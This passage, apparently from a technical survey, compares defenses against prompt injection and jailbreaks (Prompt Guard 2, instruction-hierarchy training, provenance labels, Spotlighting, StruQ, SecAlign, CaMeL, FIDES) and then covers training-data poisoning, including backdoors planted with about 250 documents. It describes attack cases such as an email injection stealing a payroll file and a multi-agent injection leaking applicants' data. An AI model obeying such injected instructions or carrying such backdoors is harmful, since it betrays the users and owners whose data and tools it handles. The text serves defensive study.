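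Version 2 of Meta's Prompt Guard, from 2025, has only two classes, benign and malicious. According to its model card, the injection label had proved "too broad to be useful". The new classifier flags explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the product's documentation, still defines prompt injection and jailbreaks separately and presents the classifier as a detector of both. Its sample code passes "injected" text to a function that returns a "jailbreak score".

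The older label was too broad. Ordinary email is full of instructions, such as requests to reply by Friday or forward an attachment to a colleague, so a classifier that flagged every instruction would flag much of an inbox.

Prompt Guard scored better on the model card's measures after the change. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, its recall (the share of attacks it caught) rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. In AgentDojo, the simulated environment for agents, the share of attacks prevented rose from 67.6% to 81.2%. Removing the injection label therefore didn't make Prompt Guard worse at stopping these injections. But other parts of the training changed at the same time, so the scores can't show how much the label itself mattered.

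The 1% false positive rate may also be worse in practice than it sounds. If 1 in 1,000 texts is an attack, 100,000 texts include 100 attacks. A classifier with 97.5% recall catches about 97 or 98 of them, but it also flags 999 harmless texts. Only about 9% of its warnings are correct, so a company that deleted everything the classifier flagged would lose a lot of legitimate mail.

### What a text filter cannot know

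Prompt Guard 2 takes only a string of text as input, so a request to send the payroll file gets the same score whether the owner typed it or a stranger put it in an email. A better classifier can't solve this problem if text is still its only input.

Let $p$ be the share of a text's appearances that are attacks. A filter that makes one fixed decision for that text must get at least

$$\min(p,\ 1-p)$$

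of its appearances wrong. If the payroll request appears 1,000 times, 990 times from owners and 10 times from strangers, the filter can block it and stop 990 legitimate requests, or pass it and miss all 10 thefts. More training data doesn't change this minimum. The only remedy is to use information that isn't in the text.

The source of the text is one such piece of information. A request for the payroll file is much more suspicious in incoming mail than in a message from the owner, and a developer can run the filter only on mail. With version 1's labels, the developer could also apply a stricter rule to mail than to the owner's messages. With version 2, the developer can still set a different threshold for each channel, but the classifier no longer has a label for commands that are merely out of place.

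A filter needs to know the owner's task as well as the source of an instruction. The assistant should follow the instructions in the IT department's email if the owner asked it to, but not if the owner wanted only a summary.

Nobody can reliably detect all unwanted commands by reading text in isolation, so Prompt Guard 2 targets only text that openly tries to override other instructions. That covers many published jailbreaks and many injections, but not the invoice, which neither mentions the assistant's instructions nor asks for anything forbidden.

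Some later results fit this explanation. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, ran PromptGuard on four sets of injections and found that it missed between 28% and 53.8% of each set. They don't give the PromptGuard version in their results. The miss rates show weak detection, but some of the missed attacks would have failed anyway. On the set where PromptGuard missed 53.8%, injections succeeded only 21.3% of the time against an undefended model.

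Two detectors built specifically for prompt injection did much better in the same tests. Data Sentinel missed at most 2.3% of attacks on any set, and the other missed at most 8%. These tests were static, and adaptive attackers had already beaten both Data Sentinel and PromptGuard. Still, the gap shows that a filter sold for both kinds of attack can be far worse at detecting injection than one designed for it.

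Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, treated jailbreak and injection detection as one yes-or-no task and compared several kinds of detector. Neural text classifiers did best overall, but no detector did best in every setting. A much simpler method based on the words in a prompt was competitive on a difficult test that included harmless text resembling attacks. These results show that one average score is a poor basis for choosing a filter for a particular channel. They can't show that jailbreaks and injections need separate detectors, because the comparison varied the test settings and didn't isolate the two attack categories.

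### Training a model whom to obey

Training might work where a text filter fails, because the model reads the whole conversation and can learn where each part came from. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with a method they called the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above the outputs of tools such as a web browser.

The training examples were of two kinds. In some, the lower-ranked text agreed with the higher-ranked instructions, and the model was trained to follow both. For example, a system message might ask for a poem and the user might ask for it to be in Spanish. In others, the lower-ranked text conflicted with the higher-ranked instructions, and the model was trained to answer as if it had never read the conflicting text. An assistant trained this way should summarize the payroll email without sending the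 file.

Wallace and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training examples to test whether learning about conflicts of authority also helped against them. They reported that a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained with the method became over 30% more resistant to jailbreaks. Resistance to system prompt extraction, which the training did cover, rose by 63%. The main drawback was that the trained model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

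This is the best evidence that a defense can transfer from prompt injection to jailbreaks. In the jailbreak tests, the user was the attacker, and the model had not been trained on similar attacks. The ranking of authority described by Damianakis and Psounis may explain why the defense transferred. A model that has learned not to let lower-ranked text overrule higher-ranked text may treat its safety training as the highest-ranked instruction.

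The improvement probably depends on the kind of jailbreak. Some jailbreaks tell a model to adopt a persona with no rules, which is a conflict of authority much like those in the training examples. Others disguise a forbidden question, which doesn't challenge anyone's authority, and users are normally entitled to ask questions. To refuse a disguised question, the model has to recognize what the answer would be used for, and examples about whom to obey don't teach that.

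The size of the gain is also weak evidence about current models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old. The researchers used existing jailbreaks instead of designing new ones to beat the trained model, so the experiment shows that some protection carried over, but not that it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

### Labeling text by its source

Even after hierarchy training, a model has to work out from markers and style which text has authority, and attackers can imitate style. Zhang and colleagues instead built the text's source into the model's calculations. They call their design Provenance-Aware Transformers, after the transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use.

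The application gives each token a number, called a ring, before the model reads it. Ring 0 is the system prompt, ring 1 is the model's own earlier output, ring 2 is the user's messages and other trusted content, and ring 3 is untrusted outside material. Because the application assigns the rings, an attacker can't change them by rewording an email.

The model uses the labels in a step called attention, in which it decides how much each earlier token should influence the one it is working on. For tokens $i$ and $j$, the score is

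$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i,\,r_j}$$

The first term, the standard calculation, compares two lists of $d$ numbers, $q_i$ and $k_j$, that the model derives from the tokens and their context. The second term is new and depends only on the rings $r_i$ and $r_j$. It starts as a large negative number, $-\delta$, when the model's output or a trusted message would draw on ring 3. A token's influence is proportional to $e^{a_{ij}}$, so if $\delta$ were 10, untrusted text would have about 1/22,000 of its usual influence relative to other text.

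Changing a finished model's calculations can damage its abilities, so Zhang and colleagues first retrained each model on about 105,000 ordinary examples with source labels, covering conversation, mathematics, code and general knowledge. They then trained it on another 60,200 examples, about 40% of which contained an injection the model had to ignore.

On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, injections from three unfamiliar test sets succeeded 17% to 24% of the time without a defense and at most 0.03% of the time with this one. The same training without the new components left success rates of up to 8.6%. When the researchers switched off the added attention term after training, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, more often than against the original model. The protection therefore comes almost entirely from suppressing ring 3, not from a general ability to recognize attacks.

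Zhang and colleagues also ran two attacks with full access to the model, and both succeeded less than 2% of the time. This is better evidence than a static test alone. However, both attacks were automated methods from earlier work, and Nasr and colleagues had found that defenses can withstand such methods and still fail against human attackers or attacks tailored to the defense.

### A jailbreak test without a hostile user

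Zhang and colleagues report that the same mechanism works against jailbreaks, although the training had included none. They tested three models on prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Attack success fell to zero on all three, from 8.42% on Llama, 37.28% on Qwen and 41.04% on Mistral.

But the researchers placed the jailbreak text in ring 3 and a harmless task in the trusted rings. They therefore tested the case of the web page that requests forbidden material, not that of a person who types a jailbreak into a chatbot. The model ignored the jailbreak for the same reason it ignored all other text in ring 3. The result shows that suppression works whatever the suppressed text is about.

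The design gives no reason to expect protection against a user who types a jailbreak. User messages are in ring 2, which the model is supposed to read normally. Zhang and colleagues formally require the model to behave about as it did before on text from rings 0 to 2. If it behaves exactly as before, the user's jailbreak will succeed as often as it did on the original model. Moving all user messages to ring 3 would stop the jailbreak, but the model would then ignore its users.

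The training examples for ordinary prompt injection had a related problem. They put the surrounding document in ring 2 and only the inserted attack in ring 3, so the labels separated the attack from the useful text before the model read either. A real email assistant usually has information showing that an email came from a stranger, but no label marking which line is malicious.

The assistant's developer would have to choose one ring for the whole email. In ring 3, the injection has almost no influence, but neither does the rest of the message, so the assistant can't summarize it properly. In ring 2, the assistant can read the message, but the defense no longer applies to the injection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate material along with attacks and suggest finer labels or an additional detector. The detector would have to recognize attacks from their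 text, which the labels were meant to avoid.

Users can also mix the sources themselves. In the ranking by Damianakis and Psounis, a user's message has authority, but text quoted in it does not. If the owner pastes a stranger's email into the chat and asks what it means, an application that labels text by channel will put both the email and the question in ring 2.

### The case for one defense

The argument for a shared defense is stronger than the dispute over names suggests. In both attacks, someone tries to make a model act against an instruction that should have priority. Attackers also use some of the same techniques for both. Damianakis and Psounis exclude collections of plain harmful requests from their study of injection, but they keep personas, refusal suppression and strings of apparent nonsense, all of which came from jailbreak research. A model that resists those techniques should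 be less vulnerable to both attacks.

The experiments give this argument some support. Training a model on conflicts of authority reduced jailbreaks that were absent from its training data, and Prompt Guard did better on agent attacks after its designers dropped the separate injection label. A shared filter is also cheaper to run, and it can block an attack without classifying it correctly. A company with a simple chatbot that reads no outside data may reasonably decide that one filter is enough.

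However, a shared defense works best on attacks that resemble each other, such as text that openly tries to replace the model's instructions. It is weaker against a disguised question from the user, because detecting that requires judging the content, and against the invoice, because detecting that requires knowing the source and the task. An attacker who knows about the defense will use the methods it handles badly.

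The clearest reason for separate defenses is that the user's role differs. In an indirect injection, the user is a potential victim and can help stop the attack. OWASP recommends human approval for risky actions, and the owner of an email assistant would probably refuse if asked to approve sending a payroll file to an unknown address. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and will approve the request. Giving the assistant fewer permissions can also limit an injection, but it doesn't stop a jailbroken model from writing forbidden instructions, which requires no access to files or tools.

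Wrongly ignoring a command also does more harm when the command comes from the assistant's owner than when it comes from incoming mail. An assistant that ignores most commands in mail is still useful for many tasks, but one that ignores its owner's commands is useless. A developer can therefore set a much stricter rule for mail than for the owner's messages. A single threshold for both will be too loose for mail or too strict for the owner's messages.

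A sensible design for the email assistant would use hierarchy training and a filter for conspicuous attacks as a first layer against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Behind that layer, the model's developer needs a check for forbidden content, and the company needs a check that compares each action with what the owner requested. A tester should then try attacks as the owner and as a stranger who can only send mail, and report the two success rates separately.

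## How far prompt injection resembles SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, the best known of the injection attacks that have affected ordinary software for decades. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it got this name because both attacks become possible when a program joins trusted and untrusted text into one string. SQL injection has a reliable fix, so the name gave developers reason to hope that prompt injection had one too.

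### The database attack and its cure

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by a name typed into a form. Here are two ways to write the lookup:

```
run("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
run("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", name)
```

The top line joins the name to the command, and only the quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. A customer called O'Brien breaks the command by accident, because the apostrophe ends the name early and the database tries to read the rest as SQL. An attacker ends the name early on purpose and adds their own commands, which may let them copy or change the whole database.

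A parameterized query sends the database the command separately from the user's input, such as a name. The database settles what the command does before it uses the name, then treats the name only as a value to look up. No characters in the name can run as a command, so the developer doesn't have to recognize attacks.

### Where the comparison breaks

Prompt injection and SQL injection both exploit a channel that carries commands and untrusted text together, which lets someone who was supposed to supply only data give commands. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the same flaw back to early pay phones. The telephone network sent control signals over the same line as voices, so callers could get free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone. Phone companies eventually separated the control signals from the voices.

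The fix for SQL injection also depends on fixed rules that distinguish commands from data. SQL's grammar provides such rules, but English grammar doesn't. "Please reply by Friday" may be an instruction to the assistant, a request to its owner, or a line in a quoted message, and a language model processes all three in the same way.

A database can use text such as a name without interpreting it, but to summarize a message, an email assistant has to interpret all of it, including any commands. Putting the email in a separate field therefore helps only if the model can interpret a command without following it.

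The comparison fails most seriously on enforcement. The database's code keeps commands and values apart for every possible input. A language model learns from examples to respect the boundary, but this learned tendency may fail on some input nobody tested. Willison calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

### Attempts to separate instructions and data inside the model

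The simplest attempt was Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three versions at Microsoft. Delimiting puts symbols at the start and end of a document. Datamarking puts a special character between the document's words. Encoding rewrites the document in a scheme such as base64, which looks unreadable but which capable models can decode. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the document.

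On GPT-3.5 Turbo, attacks hidden in documents to be summarized originally succeeded at least half the time. Delimiting roughly halved the success rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, but had little effect on GPT-4's performance on most of them.

These were static tests on 1,000 synthetic documents, all containing variations of one simple attack that told the model to reply with a single keyword. A reply that gave a proper summary but also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. Hines and colleagues expected real attackers to learn the system prompt, so they advised against delimiting and recommended changing the datamarking character at random. They acknowledged that marking is not perfectly secure and compared it to a stage in telephone history when control signals and voices shared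 a line but used different frequencies. This prevented accidental interference but did not stop people from imitating the control signals with whistles.

Spotlighting may not work for the reason its developers had in mind. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email. It worked mainly because the markers broke up the tokens of the attack text, which made the model less likely to recognize the command. If so, the markers made the attack harder for the model to read but gave it little information about where the text came from.

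StruQ copied the database fix more directly. The application passes the instruction and the data separately to a front end, which joins them with reserved tokens. The front end also deletes anything in the data that could be mistaken for those tokens, repeating until nothing is left to delete. Chen and colleagues train the model to follow only instructions that appear in the instruction part of the prompt. About half the training examples are ordinary, and most of the rest have an extra instruction in the data that the correct answer ignores.

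The front end does work like a parameterized query in one respect, because an attacker can't forge the reserved tokens. Attacks that imitated an undefended Llama model's real markers succeeded 96% of the time, and StruQ reduced this to zero. The rest of the defense depends on training, and there the results were weaker:

| Attack on Llama 7B | Undefended | StruQ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, forging the model's real markers | 96% | 0% |
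| Handwritten, with markers that nearly match | 96% | 1% |
| Written and revised by another language model | 97% | 9% |
| Found by gradient search | 97% | 58% |

StruQ had almost no effect on the quality of ordinary answers, and its developers said that it was not yet fully secure.

SecAlign, from some of the same researchers, changed the training. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that StruQ had carried over a habit from image classifiers. When a classifier has only a few possible answers, making the right one more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. A language model has so many possible replies that training it toward a good one may barely affect the probability of a particular bad one. SecAlign therefore trains on both, with a standard method called direct preference optimization:

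$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(M_{\text{now}} - M_{\text{before}})\big), \quad M = \log p(\text{good} \mid x) - \log p(\text{bad} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt that contains an injection. The good answer responds to the real instruction, and the bad answer responds to the injected one. The margin $M$ compares the probabilities $p$ that the model gives to the two answers, and the formula uses the values of $M$ during training and before it began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss $L$ falls as the good answer becomes more probable, relative to the bad one, than it was before training.

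The training data needs no human judgment, because a program inserts the instruction from one ordinary example into the data of another, and the answers to both are already known. Chen and colleagues contrast this with harmful content, for which nobody can write an exact rule.

The strongest attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time on two models without a defense, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign. Answer quality did not fall. SecAlign also lowered the average log probability of the bad answer to −300 on one model, or about 1 chance in $10^{130}$. But that is an average over the prompts tested, and an attacker can search for a prompt where the chance is much higher. Adaptive attacks, including those in *May I have your Attention?* (2025), later broke both defenses.

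### The UK's National Cyber Security Centre rejects the comparison

In August 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The post describes a bank's assistant that reads a customer's transactions. An attacker sends the customer a transaction with a prompt injection in the reference field, and when the customer asks about this month's spending, the assistant sends the attacker money. David C wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue" with the technology and that there was no sure remedy. He mentioned SQL injection only as an example of a problem the industry now understood.

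By December 2025, David C considered the comparison itself a hazard. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argues that people with web security experience often assume the two work alike and expect a similar fix. His evidence is conversations with colleagues, which show that the misunderstanding exists but not how common it is. His technical argument is stronger. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Detecting attacks, marking data and training models to favor instructions all try to impose one. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

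That forecast is less certain than his description of current models. Zhang and colleagues have since built source labels into a model's calculations, and they criticize StruQ for still relying on the model to follow its markers. Their labels come from outside the text, as in a parameterized query, but the model still learned how to use them from training.

### Designing for a confusable deputy

David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with few permissions tricks into misusing its own greater permissions. For example, a program might have permission to write to the billing records and let users choose a file for their results. If a user who isn't allowed to change the billing records names them as the results file, the program overwrites them.

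The usual fix is for the program to use the user's permissions for any file the user names. This works because the program can track whose request it is carrying out. A language model can't do this reliably, so David C thinks the confusion will remain and designers should limit the harm it can cause.

The email assistant's designer should therefore be concerned mainly with what the assistant could do if it followed the payroll email's instructions, rather than with whether a filter will catch the email. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't open the payroll file, so an assistant reading the stranger's mail shouldn't be able to either.

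David C adds that ordinary code should enforce such limits. He advises companies to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts, and to be wary of any product marketed as a way to stop prompt injection. A company that can't tolerate the remaining risk in a task may have to do it without a language model. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had been built without protection, and he fears the same pattern with AI.

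He is right that the fix for SQL injection doesn't work inside the model, but it can still work in the software around the model, and his post recommends research that uses it there.

### CaMeL and the payroll email

The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two models. A privileged model plans actions but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that can't use tools.

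Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The privileged model sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program, something like this:

```
mail = get_mail("this morning")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these emails", mail)
show(summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the mail, including the stranger's message about the payroll file, and stores it under the name `mail` without showing it to the privileged model. The quarantined model reads the message and may well follow its instructions. But it can only produce text, and the program has no step that opens or sends a file, so the theft fails.

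The program here corresponds to the SQL command, and the emails correspond to the customer's name. As in a parameterized query, the commands are fixed before any data can affect them.

Separating the models is not enough when the plan includes sending something. If the owner says, "Send the payroll file to our accountant, whose address is in this morning's mail," the program has a legitimate step that sends the file, and an attacker only has to make the quarantined model return the wrong address. Willison acknowledges that his original proposal missed this attack.

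CaMeL handles it by labeling every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where a value came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others keeps track of their labels. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call. The address came from an email, so the policy can block the transfer or ask the owner to confirm it.

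### What CaMeL costs

In tests, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but it also keeps assistants from completing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of the released code and reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but the assistant completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on one model. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, partly because small models often failed to write a working program.

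CaMeL is also slow and uses more tokens. Xu and colleagues measured 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 without a defense. In *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL averaged 81.7 seconds on a set of AgentDojo cases, compared with 6.3 for an undefended assistant. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports 105 and 165 seconds for CaMeL on two other models.

CaMeL lowers task completion less when the models are better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which one agent delegates professional tasks to several others. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

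Planning without seeing the data is still hard when many things can happen during the task. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer through its screen averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. These plans have to cover whatever the screen might show.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in the guarantee. In one experiment, where each agent was running CaMeL correctly, the main agent obtained a summary of job applications from a database that contained an injection. It then pasted the summary into a message asking a second agent to send the summary to a colleague. The second agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so its planning model read the injection and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

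This repeats the mistake in the unsafe SQL line, where a program joins a command and untrusted text. The fix follows the safe line by having agents send each other an instruction and a separate set of values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the fix. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defense, so the mechanism is better evidence for the fix than the drop from 0.2% to zero.

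Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, a stricter design that doesn't rely on a model to write a secure program. Before the assistant reads untrusted data, CapLite fixes the list of actions that change anything. It then allows an action only if the recipient, amount or file appears in the user's own request, or if the user confirms it. None of the same 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, but it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, mostly because small models planned badly.

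A design like CaMeL's can also fail to protect agents that type commands into a computer's shell. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style control adapted for such agents did not measurably reduce attack success, though this finding applies only to that adaptation. The control may have failed because a single shell tool can do almost anything, so a policy has little basis for distinguishing one use of it from another.

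### Labels without a complete plan

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that uses such labels without requiring the whole plan in advance. Each piece of data has an integrity label, such as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as a list of permitted readers. Anything derived from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels.

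Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Priya emails Alex some sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, emails Alex a question about sales. Alex's assistant reads both messages and drafts a reply. The people allowed to read the reply are

$$\{\text{Alex, Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex, Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

so the assistant can't send it to Marco without approval.

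Labels alone are very restrictive, because one untrusted email makes everything the assistant does afterward untrusted. With GPT-4o and no attack, enforcing labels on a basic agent cut its completion rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20%. FIDES avoids much of this by hiding untrusted data in named variables, as CaMeL does, while letting the planning model read the rest. The planner can also send a quarantined model a restricted question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes-or-no answer lets an attacker influence one choice but cannot contain a command.

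With its policies on, FIDES stopped every genuine attack in the AgentDojo tests, while 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policies. FIDES also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering.

Microsoft has begun to put this approach into products. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line coding assistant has an experimental implementation that doesn't yet cover all tools. GitHub's connector for agents can label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. That rule is easy to apply, but it mislabels a stranger's text if an employee copies it into a private repository. Microsoft gives no figures on how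 many attacks these releases stop in use or how many tasks they keep agents from completing, so it isn't clear how well they work.

### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Many applications don't need a general-purpose agent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that such agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models and describe six restricted designs. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

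| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any data | Change the text of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Have its own document misclassified |
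| Dual model | The planner refers to untrusted text only by name | Change the text behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change text that passes through the program |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen, but not the wording of the reply |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately make no distinction between direct and indirect injection, but the designs differ on this point. Planning in advance gives no protection against an injection in the user's own message, because the plan is based on that message. Context minimization is meant for such cases. For example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the request, so the model sees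 only the search results when it replies.

### What these designs leave open

CaMeL, FIDES and CapLite all treat the user's request as trustworthy. If the owner of the email assistant asks for forbidden material, the planner may plan to provide it, and the labels will mark the request as coming from an authorized person. Jailbreaks therefore need the defenses built for them.

The designs also create work for honest users. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and the owner has to approve unusual actions. Willison worries that people who see many approval requests will start approving them without reading them.

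These designs also don't check whether the text is true. Costa and colleagues note that an email can still make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stranger's email could also put a false claim in the summary, such as that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the owner might then pay the wrong person without the assistant taking any forbidden action. If the assistant saves the claim to its memory, the damage can outlast the email. Xu and colleagues exclude 20 AgentDojo cases from their attack success rate because the attacker in those cases only wants a sentence to appear in the assistant's answer, which CapLite doesn't defend against. The comparison with databases still holds in this respect, because a parameterized query doesn't prevent a false address from being stored.

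## Where data poisoning ends and attacks on running systems begin

If an email assistant saves a stranger's false claim to its memory, the claim can affect its answers for months, much as a poisoned message affects a spam filter after retraining. Security researchers call this "memory poisoning", although no one trains the model on the claim.

That name doesn't fit the field's oldest division, between attacks on training and attacks on a finished model. Barreno and colleagues based their 2006 classification partly on it, and Vassilev and colleagues still sort attacks by the stage at which they happen. For generative systems, they list data poisoning under supply-chain attacks, alongside tampering with the model and separate from prompt injection.

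### What the division gets right

An attacker who poisons training data needs a way into the dataset, perhaps months before the model's release, and may never touch the finished system. Attacking a running system requires no access to the training data, but the attacker has to reach the model while people are using it.

The defenses differ too. Against poisoning, developers can record where each training example came from, filter out suspicious examples, and retrain the model without any that turn out to be bad. Retraining wouldn't stop the payroll email attack, because the assistant never learned anything from the email. Restricting the assistant's access to files limits the payroll theft but doesn't correct a spam filter that has learned a bad rule.

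*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) matches defenses to attackers. Against people who can influence training data, it lists provenance records, removal of duplicates, signed datasets, scans for poison and private tests. Against people who control content that a system reads, it also lists provenance labels, but the other four defenses are different: approved sources, isolation of untrusted text, filtering at retrieval and minimal permissions.

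The delay before poisoning takes effect gives the developer time for these checks, but it also helps the attacker, because a model can pass every ordinary test and still contain a backdoor.

### Counting poisoned documents

Researchers described a poisoning attacker's power as a share of the training data, which encouraged the hope that enough clean data would dilute the poison. Kearns and Li used this measure in learning theory, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) recorded the amount of poison in each attack as a percentage. One earlier experiment on pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from web text, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data.

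For a large model, 0.1% of the training data is a lot of text. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which comes to 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, written to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

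Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Under a threat model stated as a percentage, the attacker targeting the largest model would count as about 22 times weaker, but both attacks succeeded. A developer using that threat model would also expect a larger dataset to be safer, when it mainly gives attackers more places to plant text.

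A count also makes it easier to judge a filter. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker can compensate by planting 2,500 instead of 250, which is still far fewer than 155,000.

These results have limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm, and the largest model was small compared with current products. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger's effect.

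A document is also an imprecise unit. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Getting any text into the dataset is the harder task. In the English-to-German experiment, models also needed more poisoned examples when many of those examples fell in the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of separate training updates that include poison, but they have not confirmed this.

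### Adding noise to the training labels

Some defenses work against both data poisoning and attacks on running systems. Randomized smoothing, the noise-and-vote method developed for images, relies on a proof that applies to functions in general. A classifier's answer depends on its training data as well as on the image it is given, so a defender can add the noise to the training data instead.

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, applied randomized smoothing to attackers who change labels, such as marking spam as legitimate. In effect, the defender makes many copies of the training set, flips some labels at random in each, trains a classifier on every copy and takes a vote. The guarantee for each input is a number of training labels an attacker could change without altering the answer. Training so many classifiers would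 take too long, so they used linear ones, for which they could calculate the outcome of the vote directly.

The technique transferred, but the guarantees varied widely in usefulness. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes another group's attempt to add noise to the training images. The largest guarantee covered a total change of two pixels across 13,007 images. An attacker who inserts even one new image far exceeds that limit.

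### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi started from a different defense for running models, which classifies an image repeatedly, each time with most of its pixels hidden but a different set left visible. They applied the same idea to training examples. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of many parts of the dataset based on the example's content. The defender trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote. A planted example is in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

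Suppose the email company splits its mail into 100 parts and trains 100 spam filters. For a certain advertisement, 70 filters vote "spam" and 30 vote "legitimate", a margin of 40. One poisoned message can at most turn one "spam" vote into a "legitimate" vote, which reduces the margin by two. After 19 poisoned messages, the worst result is 51 to 49, and the advertisement is still classified as spam. A twentieth could produce a tie. In general, if an attacker plants at most $k$ items and each can affect one vote, the winner is safe when

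$$v_{\text{first}} - v_{\text{second}} > 2k$$

where the two terms on the left are the vote counts for the leading answer and the runner-up. The poisoned messages can say anything, and the attacker can know exactly how the defense works. Altering an existing message counts as two changes, because it removes one message and adds another, possibly in a different part.

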